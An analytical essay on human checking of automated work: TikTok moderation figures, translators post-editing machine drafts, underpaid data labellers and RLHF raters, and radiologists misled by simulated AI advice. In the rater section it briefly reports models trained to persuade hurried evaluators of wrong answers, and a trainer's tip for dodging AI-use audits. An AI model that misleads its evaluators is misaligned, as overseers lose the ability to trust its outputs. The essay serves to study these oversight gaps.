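TikTok's April letter to the MPs contains one of the few direct comparisons over time. The last three rows appear to cover only misinformation videos.

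| | Last quarter of 2024 | Last quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All videos removed | 153.1 million | 175.3 million |
| Misinformation videos removed | 1.30 million | 2.80 million |
| Removed before any user report | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Removed within 24 hours | 87.8% | 93.7% |
| Removed before anyone watched | 80.1% | 93% |

By these figures, TikTok got faster at removing misinformation. The number of misinformation videos that someone watched before they were removed fell from about 258,000 to 196,000, even though the company removed more than twice as many in total. The number that stayed up for over 24 hours rose slightly, from about 158,000 to 177,000.

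The table is weaker evidence about the job cuts. TikTok did not complete them until the end of 2025, so many of the affected staff may still have been working for part of the later quarter. The rise in removals could mean better detection, more misinformation or more mistaken removals. The letter gives no false alarm rate or appeal figures.

TikTok says it removed more than 99% of violating content before anyone reported it. This is its most prominent statistic, and it is easy to misread because it counts only the videos TikTok removed and leaves out violations that nobody found. Suppose TikTok removes 1,000 violating videos, 990 of them before a report, and misses another 1,000. Its published rate is 99%, but it removed only 50% of the violating videos. If users then stop reporting videos, the published rate rises to 100%, while the share of violating videos removed falls slightly.

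The share of removals made by automation has a similar flaw, because it rises both when software catches more and when a company employs fewer people to catch what the software missed. The total number of videos is also uncertain. At 100 million uploads a day, 175 million removals would be about 1.9% of a quarter's videos, but TikTok wrote in its letter that violating videos were 0.5% of those published. The two percentages may be based on different definitions, or 100 million may be a loose estimate.

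More useful data should come from Europe. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report how many moderators they have for each official EU language, how accurate their automated systems are and how many decisions they reverse after complaints. To study the Berlin cuts, a researcher could compare how TikTok's German figures changed after the autumn of 2025 with how they changed for a language whose team it had not cut. Neither TikTok's letter to MPs nor ver.di's strike statement includes such a comparison.

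Staffing numbers would not be enough for that test, because a newly hired contractor and a Berlin moderator with four years' experience can each count as one German speaker, even though the contractor may have half as much time to review each video.

Appeal figures also need careful reading. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 50,000 posts and one author in ten appeals. If the reviewers recognise 80% of the mistakes, they restore 4,000 posts. If the platform then moves appeals to cheaper reviewers or software that recognises only 40%, it restores 2,000. The drop in reversals makes the original decisions look more accurate, but the platform is making just as many mistakes and correcting fewer of them. An independent audit of a random sample of posts, including those the platform left up, would avoid this problem if the reviewers knew the language and had time to work out what each post means.

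## Translators who now correct machine output

Skilled translators often stay on after automation, whereas TikTok replaced its Berlin moderation team with contractors and software. A freelancer who used to translate a manual from scratch now corrects a machine's draft for a lower price per word. Because the translator has the same qualifications as before, and often the same client, the effects of lower pay are easier to separate from those of lower formal skill.

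### Light and full post-editing

Correcting a machine's draft is called post-editing. The international standard for this work, ISO 18587 (ISO, 2017), defines two levels. Full post-editing should produce a text comparable to a human translation, while light post-editing only needs to produce one that readers can understand. A company might order light post-editing for old support tickets and full post-editing for a contract.

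In light post-editing, the editor can leave a clumsy sentence alone but still has to notice a wrong number or a missing "not". The client therefore saves a lot of time on style but much less on checking the meaning, which requires reading the source text beside the draft. An editor who reads only the draft cannot tell whether a sentence that makes sense is translated correctly.

### How much of the work has changed

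ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025*, which trade associations run with a university network and a European Commission group, received 1,322 responses, including 654 from independent professionals and 179 from language companies. The companies used machine translation in 50% of their projects and the independents in 54%. Post-editing accounted for 27% of the companies' revenue, up seven percentage points in a year.

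Translation from scratch also grew, to 37% of revenue, so post-editing had not simply replaced it. But post-editing costs less per word, so its share of revenue understates its share of the work. If companies charge 30% less for it, they post-edit slightly more words than they translate from scratch. The figures are participants' estimates, mostly from small firms.

In *Translators' Work-Related Quality of Life*, Sakamoto, van Laar, Moorkens and colleagues (2025) surveyed translators in the United Kingdom and found that post-editing made up 23.5% of their work on average, and more than half of it for nearly a fifth of them. In *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, Bowker and Rodrigues (2026) surveyed the roughly 2,750 members of Quebec's professional association in late 2025 and received 175 complete responses. More respondents agreed than disagreed that their work had shifted towards post-editing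 or revision.

Some translators choose to work this way. In the European survey, 69% of independents used machine translation on their own initiative, up from 58% a year earlier, while the share of projects for which the client supplied a machine draft stayed at 24%. A translator who makes a draft privately and charges the full rate keeps the value of the time saved, whereas a client who supplies the draft usually claims part of that value through a discount.

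### How agencies set the price

Freelance translators usually charge by the word, and agencies tend to price post-editing as a fraction of the translation rate. GTS Translation, an agency, surveyed freelancers about this in 2025, and hundreds responded, according to tcworld's *The state of machine translation post editing*. Those who gave a discount most often gave 10% to 30%, and some gave up to 50%. About 66% of respondents said machine drafts were acceptable but needed significant work.

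One member told CIOL, the British chartered institute for linguists, that their main agency had halved its post-editing rates a year earlier and now wanted to cut them again.

Girletti and Lefer (2025), in *Lost in compensation*, surveyed freelancers in Belgium and Switzerland and also found falling rates and less work because of AI. However, they cite a 2024 survey of 600 language professionals in which about 70% said their rates had risen or held steady. Both findings could be right, because a translator's average pay per word falls when clients move work from translation to lower-paid post-editing, even if the rate for each stays the same.

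The effect on hourly pay depends on speed. A translator who produces 300 words an hour at 10 cents a word earns $30 an hour. At a 30% discount, they have to work 43% faster, at 429 words an hour, to earn as much. At a 50% discount, they have to work twice as fast.

Editors paid by the word also earn less per hour when they check carefully, because ten minutes spent looking up a doubtful legal term earns nothing extra. Some agencies pay by edit distance, a measure of how much the editor changed. This can be worse, because an editor who compares 1,000 words with the source and correctly changes none earns little or nothing. Hourly pay avoids both problems, but the client has to trust the editor's timesheet, and a fast editor earns less for the same text. In a focus group that Girletti and Lefer describe, representatives of British language companies rated hourly and edit-distance pricing as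 the least useful methods.

### Why a fluent draft is hard to check

Early machine translation often produced garbled sentences, which showed editors where to look for errors. Current systems write fluently even when they get the meaning wrong. If a leaflet tells patients to take a tablet every other day and the draft translation says "every day", an editor who reads only the draft can't see the mistake. Translators told the Financial Times that comparing two texts line by line is mentally tiring, according to AI Directory's *ai tools changing translation work cutting demand for humans*.

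The machine's draft also anchors editors, pulling their judgement towards the first wording they see. Someone translating from scratch has to work out what a sentence means before writing anything, but a post-editor can approve a sentence without doing so, which allows for automation bias. Even a careful editor tends to check whether the machine's wording is acceptable, and may never think of a better one.

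### Post-edited and fresh translations compared

Despite these problems, post-editing has done well in direct comparisons. *A Productivity Test of Statistical Machine Translation Post-Editing in a Typical Localisation Context* (Plitt and Masselot, 2010) reports a two-day test at the software company Autodesk. Twelve translators worked from English into French, Italian, German or Spanish, sometimes from scratch and sometimes from a machine draft. All of them were faster with the draft, producing 74% more words an hour on average, with individual gains of 20% to 131%. Autodesk's reviewers also found fewer mistakes in the post-edited text.

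These gains help explain why a discount can be fair to one translator and not to another. A translator who works 74% faster earns 22% more per hour at a 30% discount, but 13% less at a 50% discount. The translator who gained only 20% in speed would earn 16% less per hour even at the 30% discount.

The test suited the machine well because Autodesk had trained the system on its own earlier translations and software manuals are repetitive. The technology has also changed completely since 2010. Newer drafts contain fewer errors, which should save more time, but the remaining errors are probably harder to spot.

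Counting errors also misses differences in style. Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, used computational measures to compare post-edited texts with fresh human translations in three datasets covering five translation directions. The post-edited texts were simpler, more uniform and closer to the patterns of the source language. Anchoring would produce this result if editors fixed the mistakes and left the rest of the machine's wording in place. The loss of variety matters little in a printer manual, but a publisher or an advertiser might be paying for that variety.

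### Translators and scientists edit the same drafts

A more recent experiment tested which kind of skill helps a post-editor most. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026) used three commercial systems to produce French translations of abstracts from English papers on natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Sixteen scientists from the field and four people with a background in translation or linguistics then edited the translations to a publishable standard.

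The researchers annotated 24 drafts that both groups had edited. They scored each text out of 100, deducting one point for a minor error, five for a major one and 25 for a critical one, adjusted for length. The drafts averaged 61.7.

| | Scientists | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors corrected | 255 of 353 (72%) | 194 of 358 (54%) |
| Machine errors left unchanged | 68 (19%) | 131 (37%) |
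| Machine errors changed but still wrong | 30 (8%) | 33 (9%) |
| New errors added to correct text | 33 | 26 |
| Average score after editing | 87.2 | 77.9 |

The scientists had a much higher hit rate, mainly because they knew the technical terms, but they were less faithful to the source's meaning. Omissions were among their most frequent errors. The translators may have missed terms they didn't know, or may have followed the usual professional advice to change only what is necessary.

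The comparison favours the scientists, because Minder and colleagues encouraged them to edit their own papers, and an author already knows what the abstract is supposed to mean. The translation group was also very small and included students, and all of its critical errors came from one text by one person. The result is still a reason not to treat translators as interchangeable. Someone with a translation degree can check a specialised text poorly, and agencies that offer low rates may struggle to attract the few people who know both the language and the subject.

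An agency might not notice the difference. Minder and colleagues also scored all the texts with COMET, a widely used automatic measure of translation quality. Editing raised the COMET score by less than one point for both groups, but it raised the human annotators' scores by 16 and 26 points. A manager who relied on COMET would conclude that post-editors added almost nothing. Only 16% of companies in the European survey used quality evaluation tools at all, compared with 62% of the independents.

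### What ISO 18587 requires

The ISO 18587 standard covers full post-editing and treats the post-editor as a qualified professional. According to a guide for translation companies, also titled *ISO 18587*, post-editors need the same qualifications as translators: a degree in translation, a degree in another subject plus two years of professional experience, or five years of experience without a degree. Most of the scientists in the French experiment would probably not qualify, though they corrected more errors than the translators did.

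The standard is voluntary. A company can pay for certification to reassure its clients, but the standard sets no minimum pay rate or maximum number of words per hour. A certified company could therefore give a qualified editor too little time to compare the draft with the source.

Crossley, in *ISO 18587*, an article for a British trade association, describes a revision of the standard that still requires qualified post-editors and adds guidance on deciding whether a text is suitable for post-editing. She expected the revision to be published in October 2026, but it was still a draft that autumn, and the German standards body DIN (2026) invited comments on it until 11 November. The draft's new title refers to "non-human translation output" to cover AI chatbots as well as dedicated translation systems.

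Demand for certification is weak. ELIS Research found that the number of companies certified for post-editing had stopped growing, and 22% of in-house language departments did not require any certification from their suppliers. Qualified people also turn down post-editing. In a 2022 survey by the French translators' society, cited by Bowker and Rodrigues, 57% of respondents refused it because it was dull or badly paid. AI Directory's summary of the Financial Times article suggests that such refusals may push the work towards less experienced people.

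Employees can also bypass translators. An employee who pastes a letter into a chatbot and corrects the output is post-editing, usually without training. Almost half of the language departments in the European survey worried that AI would weaken their position in their organisations, partly because colleagues can now do this without asking them. Nobody counts these texts, so the surveys of professionals probably understate how much checking has moved to less-skilled people.

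### A mistranslated greeting

In October 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a Facebook post. The post showed him leaning against a bulldozer, with the caption "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software had translated the caption into Hebrew as "attack them". The newspaper Haaretz reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. The police questioned him for several hours and released him after they realised the mistake.

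The officers in this case reviewed the Hebrew translation but could not read the Arabic original. They had the authority to stop and ask a colleague, and enough general knowledge to find a threat beside a bulldozer plausible. An Arabic reader would have seen the error in a few seconds, so the time needed for a check cannot explain why nobody made one. The Hebrew was clear, and apparently nobody doubted it.

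The arrest is evidence of what can happen without a qualified post-editor, but it doesn't show that underpaid post-editors let such errors through. Translation systems have improved greatly since 2017, and a current one would be much less likely to mistranslate a common greeting.

### Lower pay for the same qualifications

Translators keep their language skills after a pay cut, but those who want to keep the same income have to handle more words an hour. The machine provides some of that extra speed, and the Autodesk test suggests it can provide a lot. Once the discount exceeds the real saving, translators have to spend less time checking or accept a lower income. Neither Autodesk's test nor the French experiment varied the editors' pay, so the size of the effect on errors is unknown.

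The second effect is on who stays in the profession. In the European survey, 23% of independents were considering giving up freelance work. In Quebec, 29% of the 197 people who answered the question were thinking of leaving because of AI, and another 18% were undecided. British translators were more settled, with 66% expecting to stay for at least five years.

These answers record intentions, and people may be leaving because of a lack of work as well as low rates. Sakamoto and colleagues found that factors related to post-editing did not predict whether someone planned to stay. The institute's later summary, ITI (2026), reports that post-editors with unclear rates and little control over their work were more likely to consider leaving. The conditions of post-editing may therefore matter more than the task itself, though the two accounts are not easy to reconcile.

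The effects of reduced training will take longer to appear. The share of European language companies that take no interns rose from 25% to 35% in a year. Of the 48 translators in the Quebec survey who could supervise students, nearly half were less willing to do so than before or no longer willing. Almost half of all the translators surveyed had more than 20 years' experience, so they learned to translate before they learned to correct machine output. Their successors may not learn to translate first, even if they hold the same degree.

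## The people who label data and rate AI answers

Raters label data or grade AI answers for use in training or testing. A mistake they miss can do wider damage than one a translator misses in a single text, because a company may build it into a model that millions of people use. Raters mostly work before the company releases the model. They cannot see or stop the answers customers will get, so they affect those answers only through what the model learns and what the company's tests measure.

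Pay for this work ranges from under $2 an hour to about $300. Some companies have cut generalist raters and hired doctors, lawyers and programmers instead, so some of the work has moved to better-paid people.

### How choices become scores

The rater's basic task is to compare two answers a model has written to the same question and pick the better one. The company uses many of these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers by predicting how much raters will like them. The reward model can score millions of answers that no person will ever read. The main model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the main model to produce high-scoring answers more often. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, gave ChatGPT its humanlike fluency, according to *Feeding the machine*.

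Reward models commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

$P$ is the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores the reward model gives the two answers. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2.2 gives 90%. Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

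The formula gives high scores to answers like those raters chose, so accuracy raises a score only to the extent that raters can recognise it.

A small group of raters can have a lot of influence over an AI model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rate answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT (Ouyang et al., *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Any two of them agreed on the better answer about 73% of the time. Some of the disagreement was probably a matter of taste rather than error.

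### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

Suppose that 90% of careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B. If tired or careless raters flip 20% of the labels at random, A wins only 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the comparisons. The difference between the two answers' scores falls from 2.2 to about 1.0, but A still scores higher, and with enough labels the company can be confident of that.

To correct the 74% to 90%, the company has to know how often its raters make mistakes, which it can estimate by giving them some comparisons with known answers. It can then calculate (0.74 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 0.9. More labels alone will not make this correction, but the company also needs about six times as many to estimate the preference as precisely as it could with careful raters. In this example, careless raters save money only if each label costs less than a sixth as much.

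Mistakes that raters share are worse. Suppose one answer is wrong but confident and the other is right but hesitant, and 70% of raters choose the confident one because they cannot check the facts. Collecting more labels makes the company more certain of the 70% figure but does not reveal the mistake. The reward model learns to score confidence highly, and training then makes the main model sound more confident, even on subjects the raters never saw. In some experiments, training has taught models to persuade hurried evaluators that wrong answers were right. Developers usually limit how far training can move the main model from its starting point, which slows this process but does not correct the scores.

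Companies can also ask several people the same question. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. A majority of five such raters is right 94% of the time. In practice, the pooled judgements of non-experts can match those of experts on several language tasks, according to a 2008 finding cited in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026).

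But suppose that one comparison in ten contains a trap that fools every generalist, and that each generalist is right 80% of the time overall. A majority vote of three is then right only about 87% of the time, and adding more generalists cannot raise that above 90%. A single specialist who recognises the traps and is right 95% of the time would do better than any number of generalists. On a medical question that only 40% of lay raters answer correctly, a majority vote of three is right 35% of the time, which is worse than asking one rater.

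### OpenAI's labellers in Nairobi

In November 2021 OpenAI began sending text to Sama, the vendor that also employed Facebook moderators in Nairobi. About three dozen workers labelled descriptions of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse, rather than comparing chatbot answers. OpenAI used their labels to build a detector for toxic text, which it later added to ChatGPT.

*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) found from payslips, internal documents and interviews that the workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. Only the quality analysts, who checked the other workers' labels, could reach $2. OpenAI paid their employer, Sama, $12.50 an hour. Sama replied that the fee also covered its offices, analysts and team leaders, and that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax.

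The workers and Sama also disagreed about the workload. Three workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes. Sama said the number was 70, which allows nearly eight minutes each. Some passages were over 1,000 words long and would take more than four minutes to read at 250 words a minute. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and counselling.

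Some labels required difficult judgements. One worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether to classify an explicit story as sexual violence when a character's consent was ambiguous. The document that records her question contains no reply. If OpenAI did not answer, the labellers had to guess in such cases. Errors from differing guesses would partly cancel out, but the detector would learn a wrong guess that the whole team shared.

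Sama cancelled the work in February 2022, eight months early, because of the disturbing material. Most of the labellers moved to lower-paid projects and others lost their jobs. Kenyan data workers' jobs have remained insecure. RMIT reports that Meta abruptly ended a contract in February 2026, leaving more than 1,000 Kenyan annotators without work. The following month, *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) described how the Data Labelers Association was organising workers in Kenya to fight low pay.

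### Google's raters

Google gets many of its ratings through GlobalLogic, a vendor with raters in the United States. In 2023 GlobalLogic began using "super raters", including writers and teachers, to review and rewrite answers from Google's Gemini chatbot and its AI search summaries. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* reports that the first full-time super raters earned $28 to $32 an hour. GlobalLogic later hired others through outside contractors for $18 to $22, about a third less. This resembles what happened to translators, whose pay fell while their qualifications stayed the same.

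Generalist raters started at $16 an hour, according to a Guardian investigation reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). Raters described tasks with a ten-minute limit and said extreme content appeared without warning. Ten minutes is enough to judge which of two emails sounds friendlier, but not to check a page of claims about a drug.

The raters also had to cover subjects they did not know. TechCrunch reported in December 2024 that GlobalLogic had let them skip questions that needed expertise they lacked, but that new instructions told them to stop skipping these, rate the parts they understood and add a note that they lacked the relevant knowledge. Google responded that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that their ratings help it measure its systems but do not directly affect its algorithms.

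The new rule may have done little harm if Google discounted the ratings that came with such a note. Otherwise, the ratings of a medical answer would mostly reflect its clarity and layout, because those are the parts a lay reader understands. Google says it uses the ratings only for measurement, so wrong ratings would not directly train the model, but they could still lead the company to release the less accurate of two versions.

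Raters who objected to their conditions say GlobalLogic tried to silence them. Fortune (2025) reported that a labour complaint in February 2025 alleged the company had unlawfully stopped raters from discussing pay. A team leader among the super raters said GlobalLogic introduced a policy on "social spaces" after he circulated a union survey about pay and benefits. Outlook Business describes an allegation that the company replaced experienced raters with cheaper ones as demands for better conditions grew. GlobalLogic declined to comment to The Nation (2025).

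### Unpaid hours and borrowed accounts

Problems with time and training extend beyond Google's vendor. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. They earned a median of $15 an hour and were paid for a median of 29 hours a week. Most (87%) said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. Among those given an estimated time for each task, more than half thought it was often too short to do the work accurately. A union and a campaign group ran the survey, and people with complaints may have been more likely to answer.

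About a quarter of the respondents spent more than eight hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% received pay for that time. Adding eight unpaid hours to 29 paid ones would cut the real wage from $15 to $11.76 an hour. Workers can make up the difference by rushing through the tasks they get.

Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, recruits people in many countries. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that some did unpaid training or earned less than their national minimum wage. Workers interviewed for The Guardian's *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps* also described unpaid interviews with an AI. Critics have accused Scale of luring workers with high rates and then paying less. A Scale source told the newspaper that rates change only if workers choose lower-paid projects.

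Outlier's workers also said that software called Hubstaff monitored them and could take screenshots of the websites they visited. In October 2026, Euronews' *Why should Big Tech see your tasks?* covered accusations that Scale was spying on its AI trainers. Screenshots can show that a worker had the right page open, but not whether they read it properly.

The company may not know who is doing the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found a black market in accounts for Outlier and similar platforms. Outlier sets pay according to local wages, so someone in a poorer country can earn more by using a European's account. The buyer may be just as capable as the named account holder, but any entry tests the holder passed did not measure the buyer's ability.

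How a platform pays can also affect the ratings. American platforms usually pay when workers submit a task, which rewards speed, while Chinese platforms often wait until the work has met a preset standard, according to the ADM+S Centre. Checking work before paying for it discourages carelessness, but it also gives raters a reason to choose the answer the checker is likely to approve, even when they think it is wrong.

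### Raters who hand the work to a chatbot

Anyone paid by the task can save effort by asking a chatbot to do it, and the result may even be better. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared ChatGPT with workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, at labeling tweets and news articles. ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher on average, at roughly a thirtieth of the cost.

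A few months later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, looked for signs that Mechanical Turk workers were already taking this shortcut. They paid workers $1 to summarise a medical abstract and collected 46 different summaries. They trained a program to distinguish earlier human summaries from ChatGPT's, and ran it on the workers' 46. It classified 33% to 46% of them as AI-written, depending on how strict the threshold was. The researchers had recorded keystrokes, and at the stricter threshold the program flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything.

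The sample was small, and the researchers deliberately chose a task that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot. Picking the better of two answers is less work, so raters may be less tempted to use a chatbot for it. But if they do, majority voting loses much of its value. Suppose 40% of raters paste each comparison into the same chatbot and copy its choice. In a panel of three, at least two will do so 35% of the time, which makes the chatbot's choice the majority choice.

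A follow-up study, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), tested ways to stop crowd workers from using AI. On Prolific, a platform used mainly for research, about 28% of summaries appeared to be AI-written when the researchers placed no restrictions on workers. Asking workers not to use AI and making the text hard to copy reduced this to about 16%. The AI-written summaries kept more of the important keywords than the human ones but were much more alike.

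Newer measurements vary widely between platforms. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms for *A Penny for Your Prompts*. They suspected AI use in 8% of responses on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. Both groups received $1.25, equivalent to $15 an hour, so low pay cannot explain the difference. When they disabled copying and pasting for another group on Mechanical Turk, suspected AI use was lower but still at least 27.5%, and 29% of the responses were nearly useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

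Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed researchers about their own data. Of the 100 who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had noticed AI-generated ones. The true number affected may be higher, since AI text is hard to detect. Nine of the 155 researchers who completed the survey admitted using AI to help fill it in.

These studies measured summaries and survey answers, so their percentages may not apply to professional raters, but there are signs of the same behaviour in the AI industry. *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI* (Benja, 2026) describes a New Scientist investigation in which people paid to train leading models admitted using chatbots against company rules. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that in September 2026 several of OpenAI's thousands of contractors lost their jobs for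 the same reason. *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that the agencies managing these contractors audit their work for AI use.

An audit may mostly catch workers who use AI carelessly. In an article excerpt reposted by a forum user called Infrapink, one trainer says that telling the chatbot to avoid its usual style is enough to escape notice. Another says he secretly used AI for his tasks at Outlier and was then promoted to a job that included catching others who did the same. The source is weak, but the first trainer's method would fool a reviewer who relied on style.

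A company pays a human rater because it hopes to find mistakes that a chatbot would miss. If the rater submits a chatbot's judgement instead, that judgement can be useless to the company even when it is more accurate than the rater's own, because the company could have bought it directly for a fraction of a cent.

### The move to specialists

In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI laid off about 500 people who had helped train its Grok chatbot, mostly generalist annotators. At the same time, it said it would "immediately" increase its team of specialist tutors tenfold, in fields including medicine, finance and safety. It advertised tutor jobs at $45 to $100 an hour, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025).

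The change happened because models improved. Anyone fluent in English can tell whether a chatbot has written a garbled sentence, but judging medical advice takes medical training, as *Feeding the machine* points out. This fits Autor and Thompson's theory that a job pays better when machines take over its easier parts.

Firms such as Surge AI and Mercor supply these specialists to AI companies. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists the hourly rates that such firms advertise. On 4 December 2026, Surge's median rate for law, medicine and finance was $300 an hour, while Volga Partners offered $24 for the same broad category. The table compares some of these rates with the pay of less specialised workers. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.

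| Work | Hourly pay | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling text for OpenAI at Sama, 2021–22 | $1.32–$2 | Take-home pay found by Perrigo |
| Data work in the United States | $15 | Median in the Communications Workers of America survey |
| Generalist rating for Google, 2025 | From $16 | Starting pay, according to workers |
| Super rating for Google, later hires | $18–$22 | Pay reported by Outlook Business |
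| xAI tutors, 2025 | $45–$100 | Advertised range |
| Red-teaming and AI safety, December 2026 | $90 | Median advertised to US residents |
| Law, December 2026 | $20–$141 | Lowest and highest firm medians |
| Medicine and nursing, December 2026 | $37–$180 | Lowest and highest firm medians |

Advertised rates overstate earnings if the work is irregular. Mercor said in autumn 2025 that it managed over 30,000 contractors and paid them more than $1.5 million a day, according to Business Insider. That averages about $50 a day each, so many must have had little or no work on a typical day. Mercor also surprised many contractors by ending a project in which they ranked answers for Meta, and offered lower-paid work instead. The company responded that it tells people from the start that the work is temporary.

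Uber, which once employed safety drivers, now recruits contractors to train Google's AI. One of these jobs was to pay $150 an hour. But some contractors got nearly full-time hours while others got none and had to check back the following week, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The company dismissed one experienced contractor after about a week without giving a reason in its email.

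Irregular work can reduce the quality of expert rating as well as the expert's income. Dzieza (2026), in *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers*, describes workers who learned at 7 p.m. that tasks had arrived. They did not know how long the work would last, so they swapped tips on staying awake. A lawyer who rates contracts at 3 a.m. is likely to miss more than an equally qualified lawyer who is rested.

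Companies also hire qualified people for tasks that don't use their qualifications. In *I Work in Hollywood*, a screenwriter describes completing 20 AI training contracts in eight months. She judged whether a chatbot's tone sounded natural, which plausibly draws on her skill with dialogue, but she also marked when a dog barked in videos. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Some of the rise in raters' formal qualifications may therefore reflect a poor job market.

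Demand for specialists may not keep rising either. Miller (2026) reports in *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure* that xAI paused hiring specialist tutors in June 2026, less than a year after announcing the tenfold increase.

### Who rates answers for safety

Some safety work now pays specialist rates. The $90 median for red-teaming and AI safety equals the median for mathematics and science in the same listings and is six times what the American data workers in the union's survey earned. Median rates for safety work range from $50 at Mercor to $150 at AfterQuery. The rate alone doesn't show how much expertise a company is buying, because an advertisement for safety work could be for a biologist who tests whether a model helps with dangerous experiments or for someone who types insults to see how the model responds.

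Generalists have done much of the safety work that requires long exposure to unpleasant material. The Nairobi labellers helped build ChatGPT's filter, and GlobalLogic's raters encountered extreme content among their ordinary tasks. RMIT quotes an AI trainer who tested safeguards for Meta by spending "days on end pretending to be suicidal or a paedophile". A generalist can reliably recognise an explicit threat, but a psychiatrist could better judge whether a reply to a suicidal person might make things worse. AI companies rarely publish who rates which kind of answer, so outsiders cannot tell how often they assign such judgements to specialists.

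AI graders also do part of this work. *Constitutional AI* (Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) describes a method in which people still compared answers for helpfulness, but a model used a short list of written principles to compare them for harmlessness. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes a similar approach, in which a model checks answers against specific rules, such as one against lecturing the user in a refusal. These methods spare people from reading some of the harmful text. They also move the human judgement to an earlier stage, when a few well-paid people write the rules.

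Specialists in other fields increasingly do the same thing. A doctor may write a rubric, a list of what a good answer to a medical question must include, and a model then uses it to grade thousands of answers. This applies the doctor's knowledge to many more answers, but anything the doctor forgot to include is left out of all those grades. An AI grader also tends to misread a rule the same way each time, so collecting more labels from it cannot correct the mistake.

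People can check an AI grader by rating a random sample of the comparisons it has judged. Suppose the grader makes a million comparisons and specialists recheck 1,000 of them, which costs $15,000 at ten minutes each and $90 an hour. If the grader is wrong 2% of the time, competent specialists should find about 20 mistakes, enough to reveal a pattern. But if a dangerous fault affects only 100 of the million comparisons, the sample has about a 10% chance of including any of them, while the reward model is trained on all 100.

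## Experiments on whether skill and time help people catch AI errors

Specialists who recheck an AI grader find its mistakes only if they judge each answer for themselves. Some of the best tests of this come from medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's reading of an image with a known diagnosis. Skilled people usually catch more errors in these experiments, though wrong AI suggestions still mislead many of them. There is less evidence on whether more time helps, because few researchers have varied time while keeping everything else the same.

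### Radiologists given wrong advice

In a 2023 study, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image had a suggested grade that the radiologists believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had simulated the system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

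| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience mattered mainly when the suggestion was wrong. The most and least experienced groups then differed in accuracy by almost 26 percentage points, compared with less than three when the suggestion was right. If 5% of suggestions were wrong, the inexperienced radiologists would grade 76.7% of all mammograms correctly and the very experienced ones 80.5%, a difference that a small audit could easily miss.

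Even the very experienced group graded more than half of the mammograms wrongly when the suggestion was wrong. Some of those images may have been harder to grade, since the comparison is between different mammograms. In *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and medical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) also warns against applying the figures to routine screening. The simulated system made far more mistakes than real ones do, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

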